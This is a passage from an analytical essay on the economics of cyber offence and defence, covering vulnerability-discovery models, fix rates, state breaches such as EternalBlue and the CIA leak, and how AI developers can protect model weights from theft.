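When both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more effort on both sides gives the attacker more zero-days. Once the defender has found half of all the flaws, further effort helps the defender, because it leaves fewer flaws for the attacker to find. An attacker with half the defender's resources would have half as many zero-days at each stage, but the turning point would be the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. Half a wall does little good because invaders go around it, so a complete wall is worth far more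 than twice as much.

A comparison of budgets therefore needs to include how much of the problem the defender has already dealt with. A large company and a state with equal resources could be in any row of the table. AI moves both sides down the table by making flaws cheaper to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-term effect of automation was unclear, but they expected defenders to gain decisively in the long run if their tools could find most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

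The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better, because each repair is more likely to remove a flaw the attacker has found. Garfinkel and Dafoe noted that the most sophisticated study available in 2019 gave inconclusive support to the view that the two sides seldom find the same flaws. They also suggested that automated tools might produce more overlap than human researchers do. The PHP flaws of 2026 fit that suggestion, but they are too few to show how often such overlap occurs.

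A more serious problem is that defenders do not fix everything they find. If they fix only a share f of those flaws, the formula becomes A × (1 − f × D/N). By May 2026, maintainers of open-source software had fixed 75 of the roughly 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or about 14%. At that rate, if an attacker and a defender each found 900 of the 1,000 flaws, the attacker would have nearly 790 usable ones, compared with 90 if the defender fixed every flaw it found.

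If defenders fix less than half of what they find, the turning point never comes, and every increase in effort by both sides helps the attacker. The 14% is a harsh test, because maintainers had not had long to respond and have probably fixed more since. Mozilla's Firefox repairs put it above the one-half threshold. A company that wants to benefit from growing investment may gain more by spending its next dollar on repairs than on further searching.

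The model covers only software flaws. A company that found and fixed every one would still be exposed to bribery, stolen passwords and spies among its staff.

### States fail to protect themselves too

Security does not seem to depend mainly on budgets. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches, even though American agencies can also use security clearances, counterintelligence and the criminal law. For a sense of scale, the Pentagon requested $12.1 billion for cybersecurity in fiscal 2027, three times Microsoft's yearly pledge, and most of it is to protect the department itself.

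In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing some of the NSA's hacking tools online. How it got them has never become public. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, a month before the group published the tool, but many organisations had not installed it. In May hackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a ransomware worm that disrupted British hospitals and many other victims. The American government later blamed North Korea. A poorer state had got an expensive capability for nothing, so its F for that tool was close to zero.

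An insider stole the CIA's files. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing a large collection of the agency's hacking tools and documents, and in 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, of stealing and leaking them. Schulte, like Edward Snowden at the NSA, had passed government vetting. These cases matter for AI developers, who also guard valuable files that anyone with a copy can use.

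Simple methods work against governments as well. Bellovin's *The Economics of Cyberwar* describes an intrusion into a US Navy network, reportedly by Iran, that apparently used SQL injection. In this common criminal technique, an attacker enters database commands where a website expects ordinary text. The network had old systems and apparently little internal security, so the Navy's weakness was again poor management rather than a lack of money.

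The failures do not prove that the spending was wasted, because outsiders don't know how many attacks the agencies stopped, and an organisation with tens of thousands of cleared employees will probably lose some of its many secrets eventually. The published budgets also do not show how much the NSA and the CIA spent on protecting these tools. But the cases show that a company could match a state's defensive budget and still lose its most valuable files. Bellovin concludes that defence can succeed against all but the strongest attackers.

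### What the companies share and where they differ

Poor management and slow change explain the companies' known failures better than a lack of money does. Google gave anyone inside its network wide access in 2009, Microsoft kept an old key in service, and outsiders could use Anthropic's restricted model through a contractor's access. The improvements that seem to have helped most were design changes, such as Google's new internal network and Apple's memory tagging, both of which took years.

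The known cases probably make states look less capable than they are, because simple intrusions are easier to discover and explain. RAND says that most intrusions by the most advanced groups go undiscovered for years. Money may matter more in the cases that outsiders have not heard about.

The companies differ most in what a single success gives the attacker and in what they can do about it afterwards.

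| Company | What a state gains from one success | Who bears most of the harm | How the company can limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Google | Customers' messages, possibly from many accounts | Customers | Cancel keys and accounts centrally |
| Apple | The contents of a phone | The phone's owner | Release an update, which owners must install |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | A permanent copy of a model | The developer and the public | Very little once someone has copied the weights |

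Microsoft, Google and Apple face repeated attacks, so they can gain a good deal by shortening the time each attack method works. This approach does not protect model weights, because a thief needs to succeed only once. An AI developer has to prevent the first theft or detect it before the copying is finished.

AI developers have less to guard than Microsoft, which must protect all of its customers' mailboxes. A developer could keep its model weights in a few places under much stricter control than everything else it owns, which would let it concentrate its budget as an attacker does. Each additional data centre, cloud partner and employee with access makes this harder, and a developer that sells its models to hundreds of millions of people needs many data centres and cloud partners.
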